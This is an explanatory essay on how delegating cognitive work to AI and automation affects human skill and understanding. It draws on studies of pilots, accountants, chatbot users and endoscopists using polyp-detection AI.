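# Delegating cognitive work to AI: when handing off details empowers people and when it costs them understanding

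## What it means to hand cognitive work to a machine

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or an AI model, to reduce the mental work a task takes. A driver who follows a phone's spoken directions across an unfamiliar city offloads the work of reading a map, choosing a route and remembering the turns. The driver probably arrives sooner and can pay more attention to traffic, but may not be able to find the way home if the phone's battery dies. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) also includes smaller acts, such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder for an appointment, because in each case a physical action reduces what the mind has to process.

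Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, work through medical cases and prove theorems, so people can now hand over much of the thinking that a calculator could not do. People have long asked whether handing off mental work lets them do more or leaves them unable to check and repair the things they rely on, and the two classic answers contradict each other.

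### Whitehead's case for not thinking

The British mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead supported handing off cognitive work in a popular textbook, *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). He wrote that civilization advances by "extending the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking ...", and he rejected the advice, common in copybooks and speeches, to cultivate the habit of thinking about what we are doing. He argued that attention is scarce, comparing acts of thought to cavalry charges in a battle, which are limited in number, require fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments.

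Whitehead's main example was the notation for numbers. In Arabic numerals, the value of a digit depends on its place, so 5 means five in 25 and fifty in 51. This makes written arithmetic easy. To multiply 47 by 36, a child needs only the times table up to nine and a rule about where to write each result, and doesn't have to think about a quantity as large as 1,692 until it appears as the answer. The Roman numerals XLVII and XXXVI can't be multiplied this way because their symbols don't line up in columns by place value. Whitehead wrote that before Arabic notation, even dividing whole numbers required the highest mathematical faculties, and that a Greek mathematician would have thought it impossible for the whole population of Western Europe to learn to do it. Algebra saves effort in the same way. The law *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* can be read at a glance, but Whitehead needed twenty-eight words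 to write it out.

He also noticed that a skill can weaken when people stop using it. Mathematicians do very little arithmetic because they work with letters in place of definite numbers, and he reported, without any sign of regret, that many of them dislike computation and are not especially good at it. They had put their attention into something harder. His argument depends on this, since saved effort is only a gain if people use it for something else.

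In *A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"* (2024), Hales reads the line about civilization as predicting the rise of automation. That reading fits, but notation is a special kind of aid because a child with a pencil still carries out every step by fixed rules, and a classmate can check the working. A calculator hides the steps but still follows fixed rules, while a language model hides the steps and may also answer the same question differently on different days. We therefore can't judge delegation to a language model from Whitehead's example.

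### Plato's complaint about writing

The unfavourable answer is more than two thousand years older. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents letters and promises King Thamus that they will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. The king replies that an inventor is a poor judge of his own invention. He predicts that people who trust in writing will stop practising their memory and become forgetful, and that pupils will read a great deal without instruction and have "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom".

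Socrates then adds his own objection, that a reader who wants to ask what a written page means can only reread the same words. He accepts that writing can remind people of what they already know. The complaint therefore applies mostly to learners, and much less to experts who keep notes.

*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing King Thamus's prediction. Participants learned about a topic through either Google searches or an AI model, then had to advise a friend without any technology. Those who had used the AI spent less time learning and learned less. Their advice was shorter and less individual, and raters found it less helpful. Google is also an aid, so the experiment compares two amounts of offloading. People who searched still had to open the links and combine what they found, while the AI did this for the others.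 One result does not fit the prediction well, because the AI users felt less ownership of what they had learned, whereas Thamus expected pupils to become conceited about their knowledge.

Socrates' objection that a written page cannot answer questions also does not apply to a chatbot. But a chatbot may answer the same question differently the second time, whereas the words on a page stay the same.

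### Losing a skill, and never having it

Whitehead considered what a whole population could do with its tools, while Thamus asked what a pupil would still be able to do without them. The modern terms are assisted performance, how well a person does with a tool, and unaided performance, how well the same person does without it. One can improve while the other declines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that people are often more capable when working with AI but may be less capable without it than they were before, and that the field evidence for this loss of unaided ability is thin and disputed.

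Good performance with AI help can also hide how little a person has learned. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) cites research on learning which found that the conditions that make practice effortful often help people retain what they practice. A doctor who gets every case right with help may have learned little from any of them, and nobody will find out until the help is missing or wrong.

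Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person no longer practises. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) stresses that this loss is gradual and partial. The word can also mean that a task comes to need less skill than it did, which is the sense *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) gives first. A barcode scanner deskills a cashier's job in this second sense, even if no cashier forgets any arithmetic.

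Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the task from the start. Unlike someone who never learned the skill, someone who has lost it once knew what a good result looked like and may regain some of it with practice. Chalkidis and Søgaard regard the calculator as harmless or nearly so for adults, but they mean adults who already know how arithmetic works.

Understanding is more than skill. It means being able to explain why something works, predict what it will do in a new case and repair it when it fails. A pupil can do long division correctly for years without being able to explain why they bring down the next digit. Whitehead described a population that could divide, but he never claimed that it understood division.

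Much of modern life depends on abstractions, which let people use something through a simple description without understanding its hidden workings. The line on a driver's map, for example, hides the satellites and the timing signals. Some abstractions are leaky, meaning that the hidden workings sometimes affect the user, who must then know about them. In a small example from Whitehead's book, mathematicians write *xy* for *x* times *y*, leaving out the multiplication sign. If *x* is 2 and *y* is 3, the shorthand becomes 23, which everyone reads as twenty-three. Only a person who knows about the missing sign will put it back and get six.

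A protocol is a fixed set of rules, agreed in advance, that separate people or machines follow to exchange things. Phones from rival manufacturers can load the same web page because they follow the same protocols. With a protocol, neither side needs to know how the other works inside.

### Why a lost skill is not a lost ability

Cash and colleagues distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities, which headlines about AI making people stupid conflate. A skill is a learned behaviour that serves a particular task, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. A basic cognitive ability is a general capacity that many skills draw on, such as selective attention or working memory, which holds and handles a small amount of information for a short time.

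Skills come from practice and fade without it, so Cash and colleagues expect people who hand over a task completely to learn it badly or lose the skill. How much they lose should depend on how much they hand over. A student can let the AI submit the answer, read its solution afterwards, or ask only for a hint about where to begin, and these options give the student very different amounts of practice.

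Basic abilities seem much harder to change, judging by attempts to improve them. People who do cognitive training get better at the tasks they practise but hardly improve at others. When training does have a broader effect, it seems mainly to teach people to use their mental resources more efficiently, without giving them more. Cash and colleagues reason that if deliberate exercise barely raises working memory, giving up one kind of exercise may not lower it much.

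That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a capacity that is hard to raise could still be easy to lower. Cash and colleagues allow for this possibility. Schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open what offloading might do over decades or when it begins in early childhood.

The distinction also limits what a study can show. If drivers who have used navigation for years do badly without it, this shows that they lack a skill or some local knowledge. To show that they had lost an ability, a researcher would have to find a lasting deficit in their memory or attention on tasks unrelated to finding their way.

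Existing research on AI falls well short of that. One much-discussed experiment, by Kosmyna and colleagues, followed 54 adults through three 20-minute essay sessions over four months. Those who wrote with a language model were worse at quoting from their essays right afterwards, and recordings of their brain activity showed weaker connectivity during the task. Chalkidis and Søgaard count this among the findings that suggest a raised risk of cognitive decline. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), conclude that the same experiment does not establish any lasting change in the brain. Their reading is better, because people remember less of a text they did not compose, and a brain doing less of a task should show less activity. Surveys add little, since a link between heavy AI use and weak critical thinking could mean that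 weak critical thinkers use AI more often.

### Depending on what other people know

The driver with the phone relies on surveyors, satellite engineers and whoever reported that the bridge was closed, and few of these people could do one another's jobs. The philosopher John Hardwig wrote about this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He began with things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car needed its carburettor rebuilt.

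Suppose that one person, A, has evidence for a claim, and another, B, has none but has good reasons to think that A does. B's reasons are that A has the right training, has a good record and has looked into the matter. These reasons add nothing to the case for the claim itself. Hardwig argued that B's belief is still rational, even if B could not do, judge or follow A's work. A complex culture holds more relevant evidence than any of its members can master, so requiring people to have the evidence themselves would lead to the absurd conclusion that they become less rational as their culture learns more. A person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred.

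Experts do this as well. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a beam of light produced a certain kind of short-lived particle. The team spent about 50 person-years making and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Then five groups went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it.

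Hardwig offered two answers to the question of who knows what the paper reports, and left the choice to his readers. A person may be able to know something second-hand, without having the evidence or even fully understanding what they know. Or it may be that only the group knows it, so the authors should say "we know" rather than "I know". On the second view, knowledge still requires understanding, but that understanding may be divided among the group's members.

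Society therefore loses its understanding of something only when the last people who understand it are gone, not when one person stops understanding it. Hardwig required that a chain of deference end with someone who has the evidence. He also trusted experts partly because their peers can test arguments that a layman can only accept. Dellsén accordingly argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts should still think for themselves, even if everyone else may stop. If twenty specialists all repeat one colleague's answer, their agreement provides no more evidence than that colleague's opinion alone.

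The same holds if all twenty repeat the answer of one AI model. If a specialist checks the model's reasoning, the chain still ends with a person who has the evidence. But when everyone relies on the model's good record, it is doubtful whether they can say "we know", because none of them has the evidence, even though each may be rational to believe the answer.

### Four questions for every case

One question is whether the person still needs the skill. Whitehead's mathematicians could let their arithmetic lapse, but a child still needs arithmetic to learn algebra, and anyone who must take over when a tool fails still needs the skill it replaced. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted this last problem among the "ironies of automation". Fewer people may also need a skill than now have it.

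People can sometimes check a machine's result without having the skill they handed off. A driver can do so by looking at the street sign on arrival, but a patient cannot check a diagnosis that way. Even trained people miss errors. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin's *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students failed to spot a language model's wrong answers. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, as Greengrass points out, because somebody has to verify the explanation too. When results are hard to check, it matters a great deal whether an unnoticed error can cause something irreversible before a person steps in.

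A calculator behaves the same way each time, so a correct sum today is good evidence that it will get the same sum right tomorrow, and users can learn where it goes wrong. Language models produce their answers partly by chance, so one good answer is weaker evidence about the next. Programmers can leave whole layers of software unread partly because those layers behave consistently.

For any system people rely on, there should be particular people who can repair it, who practise often enough to keep the skill, and who are training others to replace them. They need not be the system's users. Drivers, for example, cannot repair navigation satellites and have no reason to learn. But if the only people who understood a system have retired, it may keep working for years before anyone finds out that nobody can fix it.

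## Pilots and accountants whose software stops working

When a computer runs an industrial plant, a human operator usually stays in the control room in case something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation takes away much of the practice and knowledge the operator would need in an emergency.

### The ironies of automation

Engineers often automate a plant because they think operators are inefficient and unreliable. They automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operators, who mostly check that the computer is working properly and take over, or call someone who can, when it isn't.

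Taking over from a computer depends on skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Someone who has spent years watching a computer do this may have become a novice again, yet has to take over just when the plant is malfunctioning and needs unusual handling. If the output then swings up and down, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is the fault or their own clumsy corrections.

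Knowledge also fades when people don't use it, which Bainbridge illustrated by asking her readers to think of a subject they had passed an exam in at school and not thought about since. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and she doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and she reported a concern that the plants depended on skills these operators had but their successors would not.

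Even a skilled operator needs time to work out what a plant is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Someone who has to take over in a hurry starts without that understanding.

People are also bad at monitoring automated systems. Laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people cannot stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the operator can't check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may not have the knowledge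 to do even that.

Bainbridge ended by arguing that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice as part of the job, but those who run a very reliable system get almost none.

She was not arguing against automation, and some of the studies she cited favoured it. In one cockpit simulator study, overall control was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots reported planning further ahead during an emergency if the autopilot was flying. Her paper is mostly reasoning and has few measurements of how much skill people lose or how fast, but aviation researchers have since made some.

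### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (the climb away from a runway after abandoning a landing) at Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. The copilot, who worked for the researchers, carried out routine requests but never pointed out a problem.

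The researchers first took away the systems that steer the aircraft. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) off. The pilots still flew well. During the arrival, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses when flying entirely by hand, compared with none when the autopilot was on. They missed more of their assigned speeds and altitudes by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant.

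Pilots had more trouble with partial automation than with none during the missed approach, a busy phase of flight. When they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with two when both aids were off.

The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Normally a flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and shows it on a map. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do early in their training but no longer practised. They remembered how to use the equipment, and 15 of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly. But seven misjudged when they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to start a descent they had just read aloud from the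 chart. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 left their assigned heading |
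| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a fault, but far fewer identified it in time. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning four to 13 times.

These results change one part of Bainbridge's argument. She expected fine control of a process to deteriorate, but these pilots had mostly kept it. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots who had not flown for four months likewise kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their procedural skill. The skills most at risk seem to be knowing where one is, what comes next and what a strange reading means, which are also the skills a supervisor of automation needs.

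Roughly every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off the stall warning more often. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the computer does lose the ability to do it themselves. That may be right, but inattentive pilots might have done badly anyway. No one tested these 16 pilots before they had spent years with automation, so the study shows that their skills were weak but only suggests that they had once been stronger.

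### The loss of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took 23 months to recover the flight recorders. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012.

The captain had left to rest, and two copilots were flying the aircraft at about 35,000 feet. Then ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

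The copilot at the controls raised the nose sharply, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but neither man called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds.

A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot switched off. The copilot applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back at about the time the warning stopped and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off.

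Much of this fits Bainbridge's account. After hours of quiet supervision, two people had to take over immediately, in turbulence, with faulty instruments and no time to understand the situation. Pilots learn to recover from a stall in their first few hours of training and then hardly ever encounter one. The BEA observed that the whole safety system relied on them still remembering how, and found no convincing evidence that airline training maintained the skill.

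But forgetting explains only part of what happened. The copilots had never trained in manual flying at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is much smaller, so "never-skilling" describes their high-altitude handling better than "deskilling". They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming.

The design of the cockpit also made things worse. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message saying so. The flight director's bars vanished and came back, apparently calling for the nose to go up. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back. Bainbridge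 had advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but this system's failure misled the crew.

Earlier crews that lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also often failed to apply the procedure and dismissed the stall warning as false, but none had strayed far from their flight path. The BEA therefore expected that other crews might ignore the first brief warnings as this one did. Nearly all of Casner's pilots, facing much the same fault in the simulator, let the aircraft get close to a stall, but 14 of the 16 then lowered the nose. Many airline pilots seem to be weak at diagnosis, but few seem likely to hold the nose up through a full stall.

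### Safer flying and the purpose of practice

Flying has nonetheless become far safer while automation has spread. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline Safety* (2024) that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, nearly a fortyfold improvement.

Engines, weather radar, air traffic control and training improved over the same decades, so automation doesn't account for all of the gain in safety. Still, if automation has weakened pilots' skills, the lives lost as a result are far fewer than the lives saved by all these changes together. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, which implies that people will handle the remaining emergencies worse than they could have, but implies nothing about how many emergencies there will be. A passenger is better off with a pilot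 who has rusty navigation skills and a reliable computer than with a sharp navigator who lacks one, and better off still with a pilot who has both sharp skills and a reliable computer.

Airlines try to provide both through recurrent training, in which working pilots return to the simulator for practice and checks. Bainbridge said reliable systems would need this investment, but the training prepares pilots less well for surprises than for familiar drills. All three pilots of Air France 447 had practised losing their airspeed readings in a simulator, but did not recognise the same problem in the air. The BEA partly blamed scripted exercises, in which trainees more or less know which failure is coming and are never startled. In Casner's study, the seven pilots whose airlines at least sometimes had them practise with puzzling instruments did no better than the others. With so few pilots, the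 study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The BEA recommended regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude, and training crews for the unexpected. Casner and colleagues wanted more practice in navigation and diagnosis, and suggested that pilots follow the computer's work more actively. But they doubted that people could learn to concentrate for long on a system that seldom fails. Bainbridge had already pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and thought training for extreme cases should therefore teach general ways of solving problems.

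### An accounting firm after its software had gone

Pilots know that they may have to take over, but the accountants studied in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) did not expect to. They worked at a northern European firm that had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books of other companies. The researchers went there to ask about automation in general, and found accountants struggling with work that the firm's software used to do.

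The work concerned fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery, which lose value over the years. A company has to record this loss, called depreciation, in both its accounts and its tax returns. The rules for the two differ, so somebody has to track the gap between the figures from year to year. Otherwise a mismatch builds up, and its source is hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, and accountants learn the job mostly by doing it.

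In 2008 the firm bought a program that did nearly all of this. Accountants entered each asset's cost and how it should depreciate, and the program calculated the figures and filled in a report laid out like the tax form. It worked very well, but in 2015 managers decided to run everything on one central system and withdrew the program, without fully realising how much it did or how much the accountants relied on it. The new system had no functions for fixed assets.

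Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between book and tax depreciation. The old program had done this automatically, and some of the accountants hadn't known it was necessary. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker to trace the errors and correct the tax reports. When a director who knew the subject well asked an accountant where certain figures came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

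Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a set of feedback loops. The firm had two ways to lighten the burden of fixed-asset accounting. Accountants who do the work attentively become more skilled and find it easier, but this takes time, while software brings relief at once. Because the program was so reliable, the accountants became complacent. They no longer followed what it did, checked its reports or kept up with the tax rules. Their skills declined, which would have made doing the work by hand harder and gave them another reason to rely on the program. The program also made the firm more efficient, so managers saw no need to enforce training, and the accountants had even less reason to pay attention.

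Nobody noticed because every visible sign was reassuring. Errors fell, and the tax agency asked fewer questions. When it did ask one, the program suggested a reply, and one accountant remembered just pasting it in. None of this measured how well the accountants could work without the program. The program could also explain its calculations. The accountants rarely looked at the explanations, but the researchers think that knowing they were there made it easier to rely on the program.

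The firm's one precaution had been to make a single accountant responsible for learning the rules and teaching them to the others. One colleague admitted that she often stopped listening at these sessions because the software already handled what they covered. The accountant who taught the sessions disliked the decision to withdraw the software and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining knowledge.

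Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on 25 interviews with 16 people and did not test anyone's skills. Some of the accountants may have lost less than they thought. Two had joined around the time the program arrived and had never learned the harder cases. The errors in the balance sheets are stronger evidence than the interviewees' memories. They show that the firm as a whole could no longer do something its clients paid for and its accountants were legally responsible for.

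The accountants began to recover their lost skills by studying old client records and the program's manual, working out how it had made its calculations, and attending courses that were now compulsory. By the middle of 2017 they were clearly improving. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024), an article for a general audience, reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed complacency. The manager has a point, since the firm had seven years of fast, accurate work before a painful period of relearning. But the accountants could relearn only because the firm still had old records, consultants to call and a director who understood the subject. The disruption would also have been much smaller if someone had done a few accounts by hand each year, or if managers had found out what the program did before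 they removed it.

### How people check a chatbot's answers

The accountants stopped checking the program after it had been right for years. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that people will accept a chatbot's wrong answers even when they have no such history with it. They call adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from ordinary offloading, in which the person keeps control of the reasoning.

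Their three experiments had 1,372 participants, who each answered about seven questions from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

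People with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted 80 percent of the wrong answers. That figure presumably covers only the questions on which they consulted the chatbot, since otherwise their scores should have fallen further.

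The drop of 15 points is a better measure of the harm than the 80 percent. Many people get these puzzles wrong on their own, so some of those who accepted a wrong answer would have missed the question anyway. The two changes in score also imply that the chatbot would raise the average score if it were right on more than about three-eighths of the questions. Most current AI models would get far more than that right on puzzles like these. People who accept whatever such a model tells them will usually do better than they would alone, but they will do worse on the few questions it gets wrong.

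Shaw and Nave also found that participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers more often if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on reasoning ability. Time pressure lowered scores overall. Correct answers from the chatbot made up for some of the loss, but wrong ones still lowered people's scores.

In the third experiment, paying participants for each correct answer and telling them after each question whether they had been right helped them resist the faulty chatbot, but they still did worse with it than without it. The experiment combined the payment with the feedback, so it can't show which mattered more. Immediate feedback is also hard to arrange at work. The accountants learned that something was wrong only months later, from their clients and the tax agency.

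## Colonoscopy before and after doctors worked with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining on a screen while slowly pulling the tube back. The endoscopist mainly looks for adenomas, growths that are harmless at first but can turn into cancer over several years. Most colorectal cancers begin this way, so removing adenomas can prevent the disease. Endoscopists get even slower feedback than the accountants did, because an adenoma they miss may cause no trouble for years, if it ever does.

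Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of colorectal cancer later. The measure is rough because a patient with one tiny adenoma counts as much as a patient with five large ones. According to *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, doctors miss more than 20 percent of adenomas, and one doctor's rate can vary by over 10 percent with tiredness, time pressure and the mix of patients.

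The AI analyses the camera's picture during the examination and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp (any growth on the lining). The doctor decides whether the marked spot is a polyp and whether to remove it. The AI can only mark what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to bring every part of the lining into view.

### Four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined what happened when doctors who were used to AI worked without it. They studied four clinics in Poland that installed the AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

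These doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of procedures (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards on days when the AI was off. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the data are consistent with anything from a slight decline to a very large one. On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3 percent (186 of 734), also lower than before the AI arrived.

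Romańczyk told Fortune that the result was a surprise and that overreliance on the AI might be partly responsible (Rogelberg, 2025). One would expect this result from Bainbridge's argument about automation. But the study was an observational comparison of two periods, and the AI was not the only thing that changed between them.

### Other reasons the rate might have fallen

The date of the examination determined whether doctors used the AI, so they can't have saved it for difficult cases and left a misleadingly easy set to examine without it. This rules out the most obvious kind of selection within the second period, but the patients before and after may still have differed.

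The later group was slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but it included more men, who have more adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 percent lower after the clinics introduced AI. They couldn't adjust for things the clinics hadn't recorded, and for 37 percent of the patients the reason for the examination was unknown.

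Newspapers picked up the explanation that the doctors had a heavier workload. The study included 1,382 colonoscopies from the second period, compared with 795 from the first, and Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, suggests that the doctors may have paid less attention to each one. But the doctors may have been no busier than before. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics filled the free places with patients from their waiting lists, whose examinations were included in the study while screening examinations were not. A bigger worry is that the patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. The study also has no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the lining, which would have helped to show whether they were hurrying.

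The fall also varied between clinics. At one, the rate dropped from 39.7 to 27.6 percent, while at another it dropped only from 21.7 to 20.9. The rate fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean. A clinic that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three even if nothing else changes.

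The 25.3 percent detection rate with AI is hard to explain by a loss of unaided skill alone. In a randomized trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors from 28.4 percent to about 34. Either they were looking less carefully even with the AI's help, or something unrelated to the AI had lowered detection both with and without it. We can't tell which from these numbers, and the gap between 25.3 and 28.4 is small enough to be chance.

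If the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. People with decades of practice do not usually lose a fifth of their ability in three months. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less inclined to feel responsible when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was running, and another in which doctors reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected a computer to help. This is more like the mind-wandering of Casner's pilots than like forgetting a procedure, and attention might come back much faster than a skill.

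### Results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss of skill persists after doctors stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres because Norway's national register records these without waiting for laboratory results. One of the researchers, Yuichi Mori, had also worked on the Polish study.

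The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The AI didn't improve their detection rate, and the rate didn't measurably fall once it was removed. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower after the AI than before it, with a confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. A modest decline is therefore possible, but a fall as steep as the Polish one would be surprising, though the two studies counted different growths.

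The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the final rate was no better than the first. This is only partly reassuring because the doctors had gained about 17 months of experience in the meantime, which might have been expected to improve their rate. The trial also had no comparison group that learned without AI, and three of the seven doctors did no more than 25 procedures each in the last phase.

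Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland was temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Evidence from Japan doesn't fit this explanation well. At a hospital in Yokohama with AI in half of its examination rooms, doctors worked both with and without it for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 matched patients in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. Unaided detection did not decline, and it kept improving among doctors who had started with high detection rates.

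That study also has weaknesses. It took place at one hospital, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), pointed out that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. Over three years, ordinary improvement could also have hidden a loss of skill.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in Okumura's study had found 31 invasive cancers in the patients they examined without AI and only 16 in an equally large group they examined with it. They suggested that the AI's boxes distract doctors by drawing their eyes to trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, too large for the AI to make much difference. They thought an unmeasured difference between the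 two groups of patients was more likely. This seems the better explanation, but such a difference could also have affected their own finding that unaided detection held up.

No one has yet repeated the Polish comparison and found a similar fall. The results from Norway and Japan make a large, lasting loss of skill unlikely, at least among experienced doctors. They provide much less evidence about whether doctors look less carefully on the occasional day when the AI is off.

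### How much the AI adds

Most randomized trials have found that doctors detect more with AI than without it. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of 21 trials with more than 18,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.0 percent of patients with AI and 35.9 percent without. The paper's own trial, with experienced endoscopists doing everyday examinations, found no significant gain. A trial of 1,373 people in the collection *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* also found no significant gain, with rates of 54.7 and 53.9 percent. Doctors who already find adenomas in more than half their patients may have little to gain from AI.

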